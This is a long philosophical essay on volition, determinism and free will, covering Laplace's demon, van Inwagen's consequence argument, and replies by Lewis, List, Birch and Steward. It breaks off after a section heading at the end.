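# Volition as freedom from predetermination, and how it differs from energy flow

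## What it means for an act to be predetermined

Volition is the power to will an act, such as raising an arm, keeping a promise, or getting up or staying in bed. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anything could have this power in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix whatever happens. Some still hold that nothing could. On their account, a being has volition only if what it does is still open when it acts and the being itself settles it. A clock presumably fails this test, and so does a thunderstorm, however much energy runs through it. An atom whose decay nothing fixes is a harder case. The argument began with people and animals, and its newest cases are AI systems that begin tasks unprompted.

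An event is *predetermined*, or "fixed by the past and the laws", if the state of the world at some earlier time and the laws of nature together entail that it happens. It would then be a contradiction for the state and the laws to be as they were and the event not to happen. Jordan Howard Sobel identified at least ninety varieties of determinism, according to Bishop's *Determinism and Indeterminism*. The relevant one here is the thesis that a complete statement of the facts about any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens afterwards. *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (Steward, 2012) takes this standard wording from a book by John Martin Fischer.

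The facts must be solely about the time in question. "Tuesday was the day before the bridge fell" is true of Tuesday only because of what happened on Wednesday, and if such facts counted, every event would be trivially predetermined. The statement must also cover more than the agent's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the case of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier, the starlight had not yet entered the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system at that time could not entail that she would linger.

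The best-known picture of determinism comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could carry out any calculation. For this intelligence, which later writers called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Laplace made no exceptions, holding that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. The demon is just an illustration, since whether one state of the world follows from another does not depend on anyone being there to derive it.

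A simple machine illustrates this entailment. It has three states, A, B and C, and changes state at every tick. Its law is that B follows A, C follows B, and A follows C. If the machine starts in A at tick 0, it must be in B at tick 1 and in C at tick 2. Because the cycle repeats every three ticks, it must also be in B at tick 100. No other history is consistent with the starting state and the law.

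With one clause of the law changed, the machine can go from C to either A or B, and nothing in the law determines which. If it starts in A again, ticks 1 and 2 go as before. At tick 3 it may be in A or B, at tick 4 in B or C, and from tick 5 onwards in any of the three states. The starting state and the law still entail much, such as that B always follows A, but they do not entail where the machine is at tick 100. This one undetermined transition makes determinism false of this world, although A and B still have only one possible successor each.

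Whether an event is predetermined also depends on how far back one looks. If the machine happens to go to A at tick 3, its arrival in B at tick 4 is predetermined by its state one tick earlier, though nothing at tick 0 entailed it. The Stanford entry gives a larger example, in which particles pop into existence without warning once every thousand years within a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism would be false in such a world, but nearly everyone in it would live a life fixed in every detail before birth. So a defender of volition needs determinism to fail at the act itself, not just somewhere in the world.

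### Caused, predictable, forced

Laplace openly treated "caused" and "predetermined" as the same thing. He argued that nothing happens without a cause and that even "the freest will" needs a motive that determines it. If a will acted in one situation and stayed idle in another exactly like it, its choice would be an effect without a cause, which Laplace, citing Leibniz, equated with blind chance.

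The argument works only if causes always fix their effects in advance, and Runyan, in *Including or Excluding Free Will*, rejects that assumption as a leftover from the days when classical mechanics seemed to explain all physical change. Runyan describes a machine whose rotating parts drive a stamp up and down, printing a brand name on pieces of tin. The machine also contains a speck of radioactive material next to a detector, which shifts and stops the motion as soon as the material releases energy. If nothing fixes in advance when the release will happen, then nothing fixes in advance that the parts will still be turning a minute from now. Yet while they turn, the machine fully causes their motion. Even if the full cause includes the absence of a release, the motion is still not predetermined, because nothing fixed that absence beforehand.

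Causes can also work by changing how likely an effect is. Suppose the open three-state machine has a lever, and its chance of moving from C to A is two in ten with the lever up and nine in ten with the lever down. If somebody pushes the lever down and the machine goes to A, it is natural to explain the move by mentioning the push, which made it far more likely. But the push did not fix the outcome, because the law still allows the machine to move from C to B with the lever down, and it would do so one time in ten. Whether the push caused this particular move or only raised its chance is a further question, since the machine might have gone to A anyway. University of Notre Dame notes on an essay by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe give the general distinction: a necessitating cause cannot fail to produce its effect unless something prevents it, while a non-necessitating cause can fail even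 when nothing prevents the effect. The notes' example of a non-necessitating cause is a bomb that the physicist Richard Feynman imagined wired to a Geiger counter.

Entailment without causation is possible too. In the first, closed machine, being in B now entails having been in A one tick ago, but nobody supposes that the later state caused the earlier one. The Stanford entry notes that most deterministic physical theories run in both directions like this. The entry also shows why predetermination worries people in a way that everyday causes do not. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the match is on, he is thirsty and he enjoyed doing the same last Saturday. Those causes look like his reasons. The claim that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail the trip is different and much more alarming.

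"Predictable" comes apart from "predetermined" just as cleanly. Laplace's image suggests that whatever is predetermined could be foreseen, but a very simple rule is enough to break the link. The logistic map is an equation that biologists have used as a crude model of a population from one season to the next:

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is a fixed growth rate. Each value of x has exactly one successor, as in the closed machine. If r is 3.99 and x starts at 0.3, the next value is 3.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.8379. The table shows this run beside one that starts at 0.301.

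| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.5419 | 0.5376 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 0.0376 | 0.0323 | 0.0054 |
| 7 | 0.4930 | 0.4351 | 0.0580 |
| 9 | 0.0107 | 0.0756 | 0.0649 |
| 10 | 0.0423 | 0.2789 | 0.2365 |
| 11 | 0.1617 | 0.8024 | 0.6407 |

By step 11 one population is at a sixth of its maximum and the other at four fifths. Vanderbilt University's *Sensitivity to initial conditions* uses the same growth rate and compares starts of 0.3 and 0.3000001. Those runs stay together for about 24 steps, after which the correlation between them is practically zero. Measuring the start ten thousand times more finely therefore adds only about 14 steps to the forecast. May's *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (1976) brought such equations to wide notice and described some of their output as "apparently random fluctuations".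 The equations contain no randomness, so restarting the map at exactly 0.3 always produces the same run.

Irregular behaviour is therefore poor evidence against predetermination. Patrick Suppes went further, using theorems by Donald Ornstein to argue that some processes fit a deterministic and an indeterministic description equally well, however many observations one makes. John Winnie disputes this conclusion. If a billiard ball moves on a table with a rounded obstacle, and one notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the table it is in, the record will look thoroughly random, but the randomness disappears if one notes its position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second. Even if Winnie is right, someone has to be able to observe the process that closely, which is harder with a brain than with a billiard table.

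The more familiar case is an act that is predictable but not predetermined. When the lever is down, a gambler who bets on A wins nine times in ten, even though the move is open each time. Similarly, a friend's choices may be easy to foresee without being predetermined.

A predetermined act is also different from a forced one. A cashier who hands over the till at gunpoint acts under duress whether or not determinism is true. Ted, on his way to the fridge, does what he wants with nobody pressing him, and that would still be true if the state of the world in 1900 had entailed it. Predetermination also differs from fate, if fate means that something will happen *whatever* people do. In a deterministic world, many things happen because of what people do, and what they do is predetermined too.

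### Two conditions for volition

The account of volition at issue here consists of two requirements. A system has volition if it has the power to do something that meets both:

1. **The openness condition.** More than one future is possible, given the past and the laws.
2. **The source condition.** The system itself, and not chance or something outside it, fixes which future comes about.

The closed three-state machine fails the first condition. The open one passes it, but nothing in its description suggests that it passes the second, since the description specifies only that the machine goes to A or to B. Most of the difficulty lies in the second condition, which requires the system to "fix" the outcome. This cannot mean that the system's state a moment earlier, together with the laws, entailed the outcome, because then the first condition would fail. Defenders of the account need a way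 of fixing outcomes that is neither entailment by an earlier state nor luck. Steward's proposal that an agent settles the question in the act itself is one attempt to supply it.

*Volition and Allied Causal Concepts* (Sion, 2004) draws a similar distinction between causation, natural spontaneity and volition. For Sion, causation is deterministic and consists of regular if–then connections between kinds of thing. Natural spontaneity is the absence of any such connection, though the possible outcomes may still be limited. Something may be bound to turn out B, C or D and never E, while no prior condition makes it B rather than C. In volition, as in spontaneity, neither the act nor its omission is inevitable in the circumstances, but an agent chooses between them. Causation thus fails the openness condition, natural spontaneity meets it but fails the source condition, and volition meets both.

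Sion holds that the three coexist, with volition sitting in causation "like the holes in Swiss cheese". For example, the Nile's yearly flood was a causal sequence that held only as long as no will interfered, and it would have continued if people had not built the dam at Aswan. Sion classes threats and rewards as *influences*, which make an act of will easier or harder without determining it, and cites as evidence that people under threat of violence sometimes refuse to comply. This shows only that threats alone do not determine what people do. A determinist can accept that, because determinism concerns the complete state of the world, and a threat is a tiny part of it.

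Sion also describes volition largely by what it is not. The act could not have occurred without the agent, but the agent's presence does not guarantee it. When the act does occur, the agent somehow makes it occur. Sion concedes that if–then statements cannot capture this last step, and appeals to introspection, saying that people are directly aware of willing. Even if they are, introspection shows a person only the act that took place, while the openness condition concerns what else could have taken place with everything else the same. Sion admits that exactly the same conditions never recur, and suggests that people may know their freedom by intuition or may extrapolate it from roughly similar occasions. This is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts the intuition. The division is more useful for laying out the options than for showing that anything falls under the third heading. Sion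 also adds features that the two conditions leave out, among them a soul and some degree of consciousness.

Many philosophers reject the account, usually because they reject its first condition. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. *Incompatibilism* is the view that free will, or agency itself, cannot exist if determinism is true. *Libertarianism*, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, is the view that incompatibilism is true and free will exists, so determinism is false. Compatibilists can also speak of volition, but they mean something like acting on one's own desires without obstruction, which Ted does whether or not his world is deterministic.

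To avoid merely verbal disputes, "volition" from here on has only the two-part sense, which is narrower than the everyday sense in which any deliberate movement counts. "Agency" means the power to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or passing on changes. Steward thinks even this power is incompatible with determinism, but most philosophers of action disagree, so "agency" here implies neither view. "Free will" means whatever control over their acts people need in order to be responsible for them. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether that control requires openness.

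## Whether a predetermined act can be up to the agent

No predetermined act can count as volition in the two-part sense, because the openness condition rules it out by definition. A compatibilist can grant this and ask why it matters. If Ted's trip to the fridge can be up to Ted even though it is predetermined, then people can have the control they care about without openness. The best-known argument against the view that a predetermined act can be up to the agent is the *consequence argument*, which the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen published in 1975 and restated in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Van Inwagen starts from the premise that nobody can do anything about the distant past or the laws of nature. He argues that if determinism is true, whatever people do is a consequence of those two things, so nobody can do anything about that either.

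### The judge who kept his hand down

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a judge who can save a condemned criminal by raising his right hand, the sign for clemency, at a certain time. The judge's arm works, nobody has drugged or threatened him, and he has thought the matter over calmly. He keeps his hand down and the criminal dies. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

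The argument uses an odd phrase, to "render a proposition false". Someone who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the proposition that he did not get there by then. This is a clumsy way to talk about Chicago, but it makes it possible to ask what people could have done about much larger propositions, such as a complete description of the world. Let P0 be the complete state of the world at some instant before the judge's birth, P its complete state at T, and L all the laws of physics taken together. The argument then runs as follows:

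1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. If that is so, and the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P0 and L entail P, he could have rendered the conjunction of P0 and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that conjunction false, he could have rendered L false.
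6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 1 is the definition of determinism. Steps 2 and 3 hold because a raised hand makes an observable difference, and van Inwagen counts every observable difference as a difference in the state of the world. Step 4 follows logically, because if P0 and L entail P, then anything that makes P false also makes it false that P0 and L are both true.

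Van Inwagen supports step 5 with a comparison. He can falsify the combined claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 *and* that he never visits Alaska, but only by going to Alaska, since it is too late to do anything about the Armada. P0 likewise concerns only a time before the judge was born, so if the judge could falsify P0-and-L at all, he would have to do it by falsifying L.

Van Inwagen regards step 6 as the central step in the argument. Suppose that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that Jones, a physicist, could build an accelerator that drives protons at twice that speed, and never builds it because of the cost. Then the proposition that nothing travels faster than light is true but is not a law, because Jones could have run an experiment that falsified it. A proposition that somebody could falsify merely by raising a hand is not a law either. The argument relies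 on nothing peculiar to this judge, so a parallel one applies to any act that anybody leaves undone.

Much of the later debate concerns a more compact version from the 1983 book, which uses an operator, N, and two rules, *Alpha* and *Beta*. Information Philosopher, a website on the free-will debate, reproduces a summary of the definitions. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. Under Alpha, if p is logically necessary, then Np. Under Beta, if Np and N(if p then q), then Nq. Alpha is hard to doubt, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta seems nearly as hard to doubt. Nobody has a choice about whether the sun will burn out, or about whether the Earth will go dark if it does, so it seems to follow that nobody has a choice about whether the Earth will go dark.

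*When the Will is Free* gives the derivation in seven lines. In the table, □ means "it is logically necessary that", ⊃ means "if … then", and P stands for any truth, for example, that the judge kept his hand down.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P0 & L) ⊃ P) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(P0 ⊃ (L ⊃ P)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(P0 ⊃ (L ⊃ P)) | Line 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | N P0 | Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past |
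| 5 | N(L ⊃ P) | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | N L | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | N P | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta |

### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first noticed that Alpha and Beta together imply a further rule: if Np and Nq, then N(p and q). It is a logical truth that if p, then (if q, then p and q), so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta with Np gives N(if q, then p and q), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p and q).

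Suppose Sally has a fair coin that she could toss but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. By the further rule, nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But Sally did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. So one of the two rules must be wrong, and it can hardly be Alpha.

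Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and in 2000 changed the meaning of N. Roughly, Np now requires that p would still have been true if people had done any of the other things they were able to do. Sally was able to toss the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so N no longer applies to "the coin does not land heads" and the counterexample fails. On this reading Beta is valid, because if p and "if p then q" are both true in every future that people could have brought about, q is true in all of them too.

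Another repair keeps the original N but weakens the rule, so that Nq is derived from Np and the *logical necessity* of "if p then q". This rule cannot be used to combine the two facts about the coin, but the argument then needs a single premise that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, in place of lines 4 and 6. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya, 2024) lists other improved versions, including Finch's from 2013 and Gustafsson's from 2017.

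McKay and Johnson therefore found a real mistake, but it helps compatibilists little. The 1975 argument never used Beta, the faulty rule, and the repaired versions don't use it either. The remaining disputes are over what it means to say that someone could have done something, and whether the past and the laws are beyond everyone's control in the sense the argument requires.

### "He would have, if he had chosen to"

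An old compatibilist reply, found in G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, is the *conditional analysis*. To say that the judge could have raised his hand is to say that he would have raised it if he had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world. His arm was healthy and nothing held it down, so it would have gone up if he had chosen to raise it. The analysis also explains why a judge with a paralysed arm could not have raised his hand, since it would have stayed down even if he had chosen to raise it.

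Van Inwagen replies with a dilemma, in which he replaces every "could have" in the seven steps with the matching "would have, if he had chosen to". If all the premises are still true, the argument is sound by the compatibilist's own standards. If one of them is now false, that shows only that the analysis gets "could have" wrong, since van Inwagen has already argued for each premise without assuming anything about the analysis. This reply is less decisive than it looks, because a compatibilist who is confident of the analysis can treat the same conflict as a reason to distrust van Inwagen's arguments for that premise. Settling the dispute requires cases, independent of this argument, in which the analysis gives the wrong result.

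The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave the example of a woman with a severe phobia of spiders. She would touch a spider if she chose to, since her hand works. But the phobia prevents her from choosing to, so it seems that she cannot touch it. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, is not convinced by this picture of phobias. A phobia is a kind of fear, and fears generally make people want to avoid things. On that view, she *can* choose to touch the spider but very much does not want to.

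Schwarz may be right about spiders, but List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, stipulates a case that does not depend on how phobias work, in which an agent's obsession is so deep that he is psychologically incapable of even trying to do anything else. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried. List also adapts a logical test from Lehrer. Suppose an agent does not try to do X, and that if he does not try, he cannot do it. Then he cannot do X, but it could still be true that he would do it if he tried. So "can" and "would, if he tried" cannot mean the same thing.

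Some recent compatibilists replace the conditional with a disposition. On their view, an agent can do otherwise if he is generally disposed to succeed when he tries in suitable circumstances. In response, List gives the example of a pianist who can usually play a Beethoven sonata without a mistake but freezes at an audition. The pianist still has the general disposition, but it is little help during the audition.

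We can also ask whether the judge could have *chosen* to raise his hand. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature entail his choice as well as his inaction. Saying that he would have chosen differently if he had chosen to choose differently only raises the same question about that earlier choice. The conditional analysis does identify something that matters, whether an act depends on what the agent chooses, but it is much less plausible as an account of what was open to him.

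### Breaking a law, and doing what would need a broken law

Unlike the conditional analysis, David Lewis's 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" identifies which of van Inwagen's premises is false. Lewis distinguishes two senses of "could have rendered false." In the *weak* sense, I could have rendered a proposition false if I was able to do something and the proposition would have been false had I done it. In the *strong* sense, my act itself, or something it caused, would have had to make the proposition false. Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, locates the difference in a principle that Lewis rejects: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen.

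One of Schwarz's examples, which he uses for a different purpose, shows why someone might reject it. Jack needs to get to town. He could take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, which he is not. In one sense, if he hired it, he would be rich. But telling him to hire it in order to become rich would be poor advice.

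In a deterministic world, if the judge had raised his hand, either the past or the laws would have had to be different. Lewis holds that the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a small event, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, would have violated the actual laws. The hand would then have gone up in the ordinary way. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, stresses that the violation comes before the raised hand, which does not cause it.

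The judge therefore had only the weak ability to render a law false, meaning that he could have done something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. Jones would have had the strong ability, because his accelerator experiment would itself have sent protons past the speed of light. Lewis agrees that nobody has this strong ability. On the weak reading, Lewis rejects step 6, that the judge could not have rendered L false. On the strong reading, he accepts step 6 and rejects step 5. Raising the hand would itself have falsified P0-and-L, which entails that the hand stays down, but it would not have falsified L, because the earlier violation would already have done so.

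The operator N has the same ambiguity. Fischer (2016) defines a proposition as "power necessary" for a person if it is true and the person is not free to do anything such that, if he did it, the proposition would not be true. This definition uses the weak sense, in which Lewis denies that the laws are beyond the judge's power.

Lewis's reply shows that someone can reject the argument without believing in superhuman powers. It is less clear that the reply leaves the judge with a real ability. For the hand to go up, something must first happen that the actual past and laws rule out, and the judge has no control over whether it happens. An incompatibilist will say that this is what it means to be unable to raise one's hand. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action in a deterministic world would require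 an ability to perform miracles. But Beebee also argues that Lewis's own view of laws gives him no way to exclude such an ability, and she recommends a broadly conditional account of abilities to solve the problem. If she is right, Lewis's reply depends on an account that incompatibilists tend to reject, for reasons like Lehrer's.

Schwarz raises a different difficulty, about rational choice. Jocasta believes that the universe obeys a particular set of deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants only to tell the truth, so clearly she should answer yes. But on Lewis's account, if she had answered no, the universe would *not* have obeyed those laws, so that answer would have been true as well. If she is slightly less than certain, "no" even looks like the better choice. Either answer would be true if the universe obeys the laws, but if it doesn't, "yes" is false and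 "no" would almost certainly have been true.

Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary does not solve the problem. Cian Dorr and others hold that if Jocasta had answered differently, the laws would have been the same and the entire history of the universe slightly different. But the same problem arises if she is asked about some past event that would have been different had she said no. Schwarz concludes that the puzzle arises for any agent with more than one option, whether or not we call the choice free.

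According to *No easy compatibilism*, many philosophers think that giving up a fixed past or fixed laws is too great a concession. The next reply is an attempt to keep both.

### Open to the agent, closed to the physicist

Some compatibilists drop the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise. They point to Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other", or to Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible for acts they could not have avoided. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, keeps the requirement. On his reading, Luther *could* have recanted, though not without betraying his values. List also rejects the conditional analysis. For him, "the judge could have raised his hand" means that doing so was unconditionally possible, and he thinks this can be true in a deterministic world.

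List points out that determinism is a thesis about what is physically possible. To conclude that only one course of action is possible *for the agent*, one must also assume that whatever is physically impossible is also impossible for the agent. List denies this. A theory of human action describes people in terms of states such as wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, rather than particle by particle. In List's terms, the agent's state *supervenes* on the physical state, meaning that the first cannot vary unless the second does. But the physical state can vary without changing the agent's state, because many different arrangements of neurons could realise the same state of the agent.

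A simple example is a judge with only four possible physical states, or *micro-states*. The judge is undecided in micro-states 1 and 2, so they belong to the same *macro-state*. The judge's hand is up in micro-state 3 and down for good in micro-state 4.

| Micro-state now | Macro-state now | Micro-state next | Macro-state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | 3 | Hand up |
| 2 | Undecided | 4 | Hand down |
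| 3 | Hand up | 3 | Hand up |
| 4 | Hand down | 4 | Hand down |

Every micro-state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic. Anyone who knows that the judge is in micro-state 2 can work out that his hand will stay down. But the macro-state "undecided" has two possible successors. List defines a history as possible at a given time if it matches the actual history up to that time and the laws allow it. Only the actual history meets this definition at the micro-level, but at the macro-level both "undecided, hand up, hand up" and "undecided, hand down, hand down" do, because they share the first step. Both are therefore possible for the judge while he is undecided, which is all List means by the possibility of doing otherwise.

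Grouping micro-states together does not always produce this openness. Suppose the law instead takes the judge round a loop, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 4 and back to 1. "Undecided" still has two possible successors when considered alone. But List holds the whole macro-level past fixed, and here that past usually settles which successor follows. If the judge has just had his hand up, he must be in micro-state 2, and his hand will go down next. He has alternatives only at the first step, and only if he starts out undecided. A real brain has vastly more micro-states, so its openness need not run out so quickly. Whether a person's psychological past leaves the next act open is therefore an empirical question in psychology.

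List accepts this. If psychologists discovered that a person's mental states and circumstances always fix what he does next, List would give up his case for free will. He doubts they will, because genes, upbringing, education and the like usually explain only part of the variation in how people behave. Van Inwagen, unlike List, thinks physical determinism rules out free will. But his "laws of physics" exclude any laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and in 1975 he left open that a determinism based on laws of that kind might be compatible with free will.

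### Is the openness real?

The obvious objection is that nothing about the four-state judge is open. If he is in micro-state 1, his hand will go up. "Undecided" leaves the matter open only because the word does not distinguish micro-state 1 from micro-state 2, but he is still in one or the other. Rounding can produce the same kind of openness. In the logistic map, with the same growth rate as before, a population of 0.30 leads to about 0.84, and one of 0.34 leads to about 0.90. Someone who records populations to one decimal place will write 0.3 in both cases, followed by 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, but nobody would conclude from this that the population had two futures open to it.

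List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, gives three answers to this complaint. The main one is that the sciences, not just physics, are our best guide to what is real. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to infer that nobody is unemployed. Economists need the concept to explain what they observe, and it conflicts with nothing in physics. The human sciences need the concept of choice in the same way. To explain why one taxi driver went to Victoria Station and another to King's Cross, we say that each understood the passenger and decided to go there. Describing every particle in both cabs would not reveal what the two trips had in common. Since these explanations treat people as choosing between options, List concludes that we should take the options to be real. This also answers the rounding example, because no science depends on populations to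 one decimal place.

List next answers that the complaint merely repeats that the system is deterministic at the micro-level, which he granted from the start. Macro-level indeterminism means that the *macro-state* does not fix what follows, and in the example it doesn't. That is correct by definition, but the critic's point is that indeterminism in this sense is the wrong thing to look for when asking whether the act was up to the judge.

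The remaining answer is that there may be no bottom level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that one can coherently describe a world with infinitely many levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. In such a world it would make no sense to ask whether things are *really* determined, so openness need not be relative to a privileged bottom level. This answer helps little if our world does have a bottom level, and List himself presents the scenario as hypothetical.

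The argument therefore has to depend mostly on the appeal to science, and someone could accept that people are agents without accepting all of that appeal. Theories of choice may require only options that the agent *believes* to be open. List replies that economists already distinguish the options people have from the smaller "consideration set" they pay attention to, so the wider set must be something more than what people have in mind. He adds that if the options were only believed to be open, people would be wrong every time they deliberate.

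Schwarz gives a reason to think that such an error would be harmless, and even useful. He considers how to design a robot that chooses between motor commands. The robot needs information about what each command is likely to bring about, such as a raised arm. It would be better off without information about what would have led it to pick that command, because with that information it might choose a command just because it preferred the past that went with it. Such a robot would treat its options as interventions from outside the causal order, and it would always face several of them, whatever the physics of its circuits. Schwarz suspects that evolution built people in roughly this way. If so, our inability to deliberate, or explain deliberation, without a list of options is weak evidence that more than one of them could really have come about.

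List also argues from ordinary speech. The linguist Angelika Kratzer observed that "can" always carries an unspoken "in view of". We can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, List argues, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not the position of every particle in ancient Rome. List is probably right about what people usually mean, but this does not show that it is improper to use "could" in a broader sense. Someone who has just learned that the world is deterministic may well want to ask whether Brutus could have held back in view of *everything*.

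### Putting the two levels back together

In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), List argues that van Inwagen's consequence argument makes a category mistake. Its premises are about the physical past and physical laws, while its conclusion is about an act, which belongs to the level of agents. A purely physical version of the argument reaches no conclusion about agents, and a purely agent-level version would need deterministic laws of psychology, which nobody has.

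Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, reconnects the levels by adding one item to the things that nobody can alter, namely the mapping from physical states to states of the agent. If determinism is true and the agent's state supervenes on the physical state, then the initial state of the universe, the physical laws and this mapping jointly entail what the agent does. If nobody has a choice about any of the three, it follows by repeated use of Beta that nobody has a choice about the act.

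In the four-state example, suppose the judge starts in micro-state 1 and his hand goes up. It would have stayed down only if one of three things had been different. He could have started in micro-state 2, which changes the past. Micro-state 1 could have led to 4, which changes the law. Or micro-state 3 could have counted as having the hand down, which changes the mapping. The judge doesn't seem able to bring about any of these changes.

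Birch's argument so far relies on the *bridging principle* that a future is possible for an agent only if it is also physically possible. List would presumably object that this changes the meaning of the agent's "can". Birch replies that people mix the levels in everyday speech. "I can try to stop a virus spreading, but I cannot stop it mutating" is true and makes sense, although a mutation is a physical event. List himself has to mix the levels to say that one supervenes on the other. His framework also cannot show that the bridging principle is false, because it defines possibility for the agent by holding only the agent-level past fixed. That definition assumes compatibilism, so it cannot be used to argue for it.

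Birch admits that a compatibilist can still reject the bridging principle. But the compatibilist would then have to say that the judge in micro-state 1 can do something physically impossible for him at that moment, and Birch expects many compatibilists to balk at that.

Others have attacked List's account. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he argues List is committed to, and derives from it that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts bear on what an agent can do. Even Knowles, who thinks compatibilists should make more of the different kinds of possibility, calls List's agent-level version questionable in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*.

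The openness condition concerns the whole past, including the state of every particle. List defends the claim that more than one future is possible given the past as a psychologist would describe it. This may well be enough for praise, blame and everyday deliberation, but it does not meet the openness condition, so a defender of volition in the two-part sense cannot rely on it. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List agrees with Steward that agency itself, not only free will, requires several open courses of action, but he still locates the openness at the level of agents, while Steward requires it in the world as a whole.

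### What philosophers and other people think

Most philosophers do not accept the consequence argument's conclusion. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, published in 2023, in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. The rest include libertarians, people who think there is no free will, and those who gave some other answer.

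The figure is a little hard to interpret. Moore, Lewis and List are all compatibilists, but they disagree about which step of the argument fails and about what "could have done otherwise" means. Some compatibilists do not think that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. The meaning of "compatibilism" has also changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes that many contemporary writers use the word for the view that determinism leaves room for *moral responsibility*, which is a different claim. The majority is therefore good evidence that van Inwagen has not persuaded the profession, but weaker evidence that any particular reply to him works.

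People outside philosophy seem to lean the other way. Carstensen, Sellmaier, Taylor and Deroy put their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, "Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism". Dualists believe that the mind is something more than the body, and physicalists deny it. The agreement between the two groups suggests that people don't have to believe in a soul to see a conflict between free will and determinism. List cites the paper as evidence that people ordinarily think of a free choice as a fork in the road. In *Agential possibilities* he was more cautious, saying that earlier studies suggested many people see a tension between determinism and making choices but were not fully conclusive.

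List takes such intuitions as a reason to keep alternative possibilities in the definition of free will, but they fit only part of his account. He agrees with the public that a free choice requires alternatives. He also holds that an agent would still have alternatives if physical determinism were true, which people in these studies tend to deny.

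## Agency as settling what happens

Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, argues that a deterministic world would contain no actions and no agents. She calls this view *agency incompatibilism* and defends it in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. Philosophers usually ask whether people could have done otherwise because it seems unfair to blame someone for an act he could not have avoided. Steward thinks determinism raises a problem before the question of blame, since nobody can deserve blame unless there is an act and an agent who performed it. Her view covers actions as different as a judge signing a reprieve, a man absent-mindedly scratching his ear and a starling hunting for worms.

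The argument has three premises:

1. To act is to settle something about one's own body at the time of acting.
2. Nothing can settle, at that time, what the past and the laws have already fixed.
3. Some animals, including people, act.

If determinism were true, the past and the laws of nature would already have fixed everything, so no animal would settle anything or act. Since some animals do act, determinism is false. This argument goes further than the consequence argument, which covers only what would follow if determinism were true.

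*Settling* is Steward's term for acting in a way that closes a question left open until then. When the starling takes off, it settles whether it leaves the lawn at noon. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, suggests a more exact version, in which an action settles whether something is so if the action suffices for one answer and nothing earlier sufficed for either.

Settling therefore joins the openness condition to the source condition. Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, argues that an animal can be a true source only if it has some leeway. When a thrown brick breaks a window, we look past the brick to the thrower for the source of the damage. If earlier events wholly caused an animal's movements, we would have to look past the animal in the same way. Steward allows that earlier events influence animals, but she thinks the animal itself has to turn that influence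 into movement.

### Movements with the right causes

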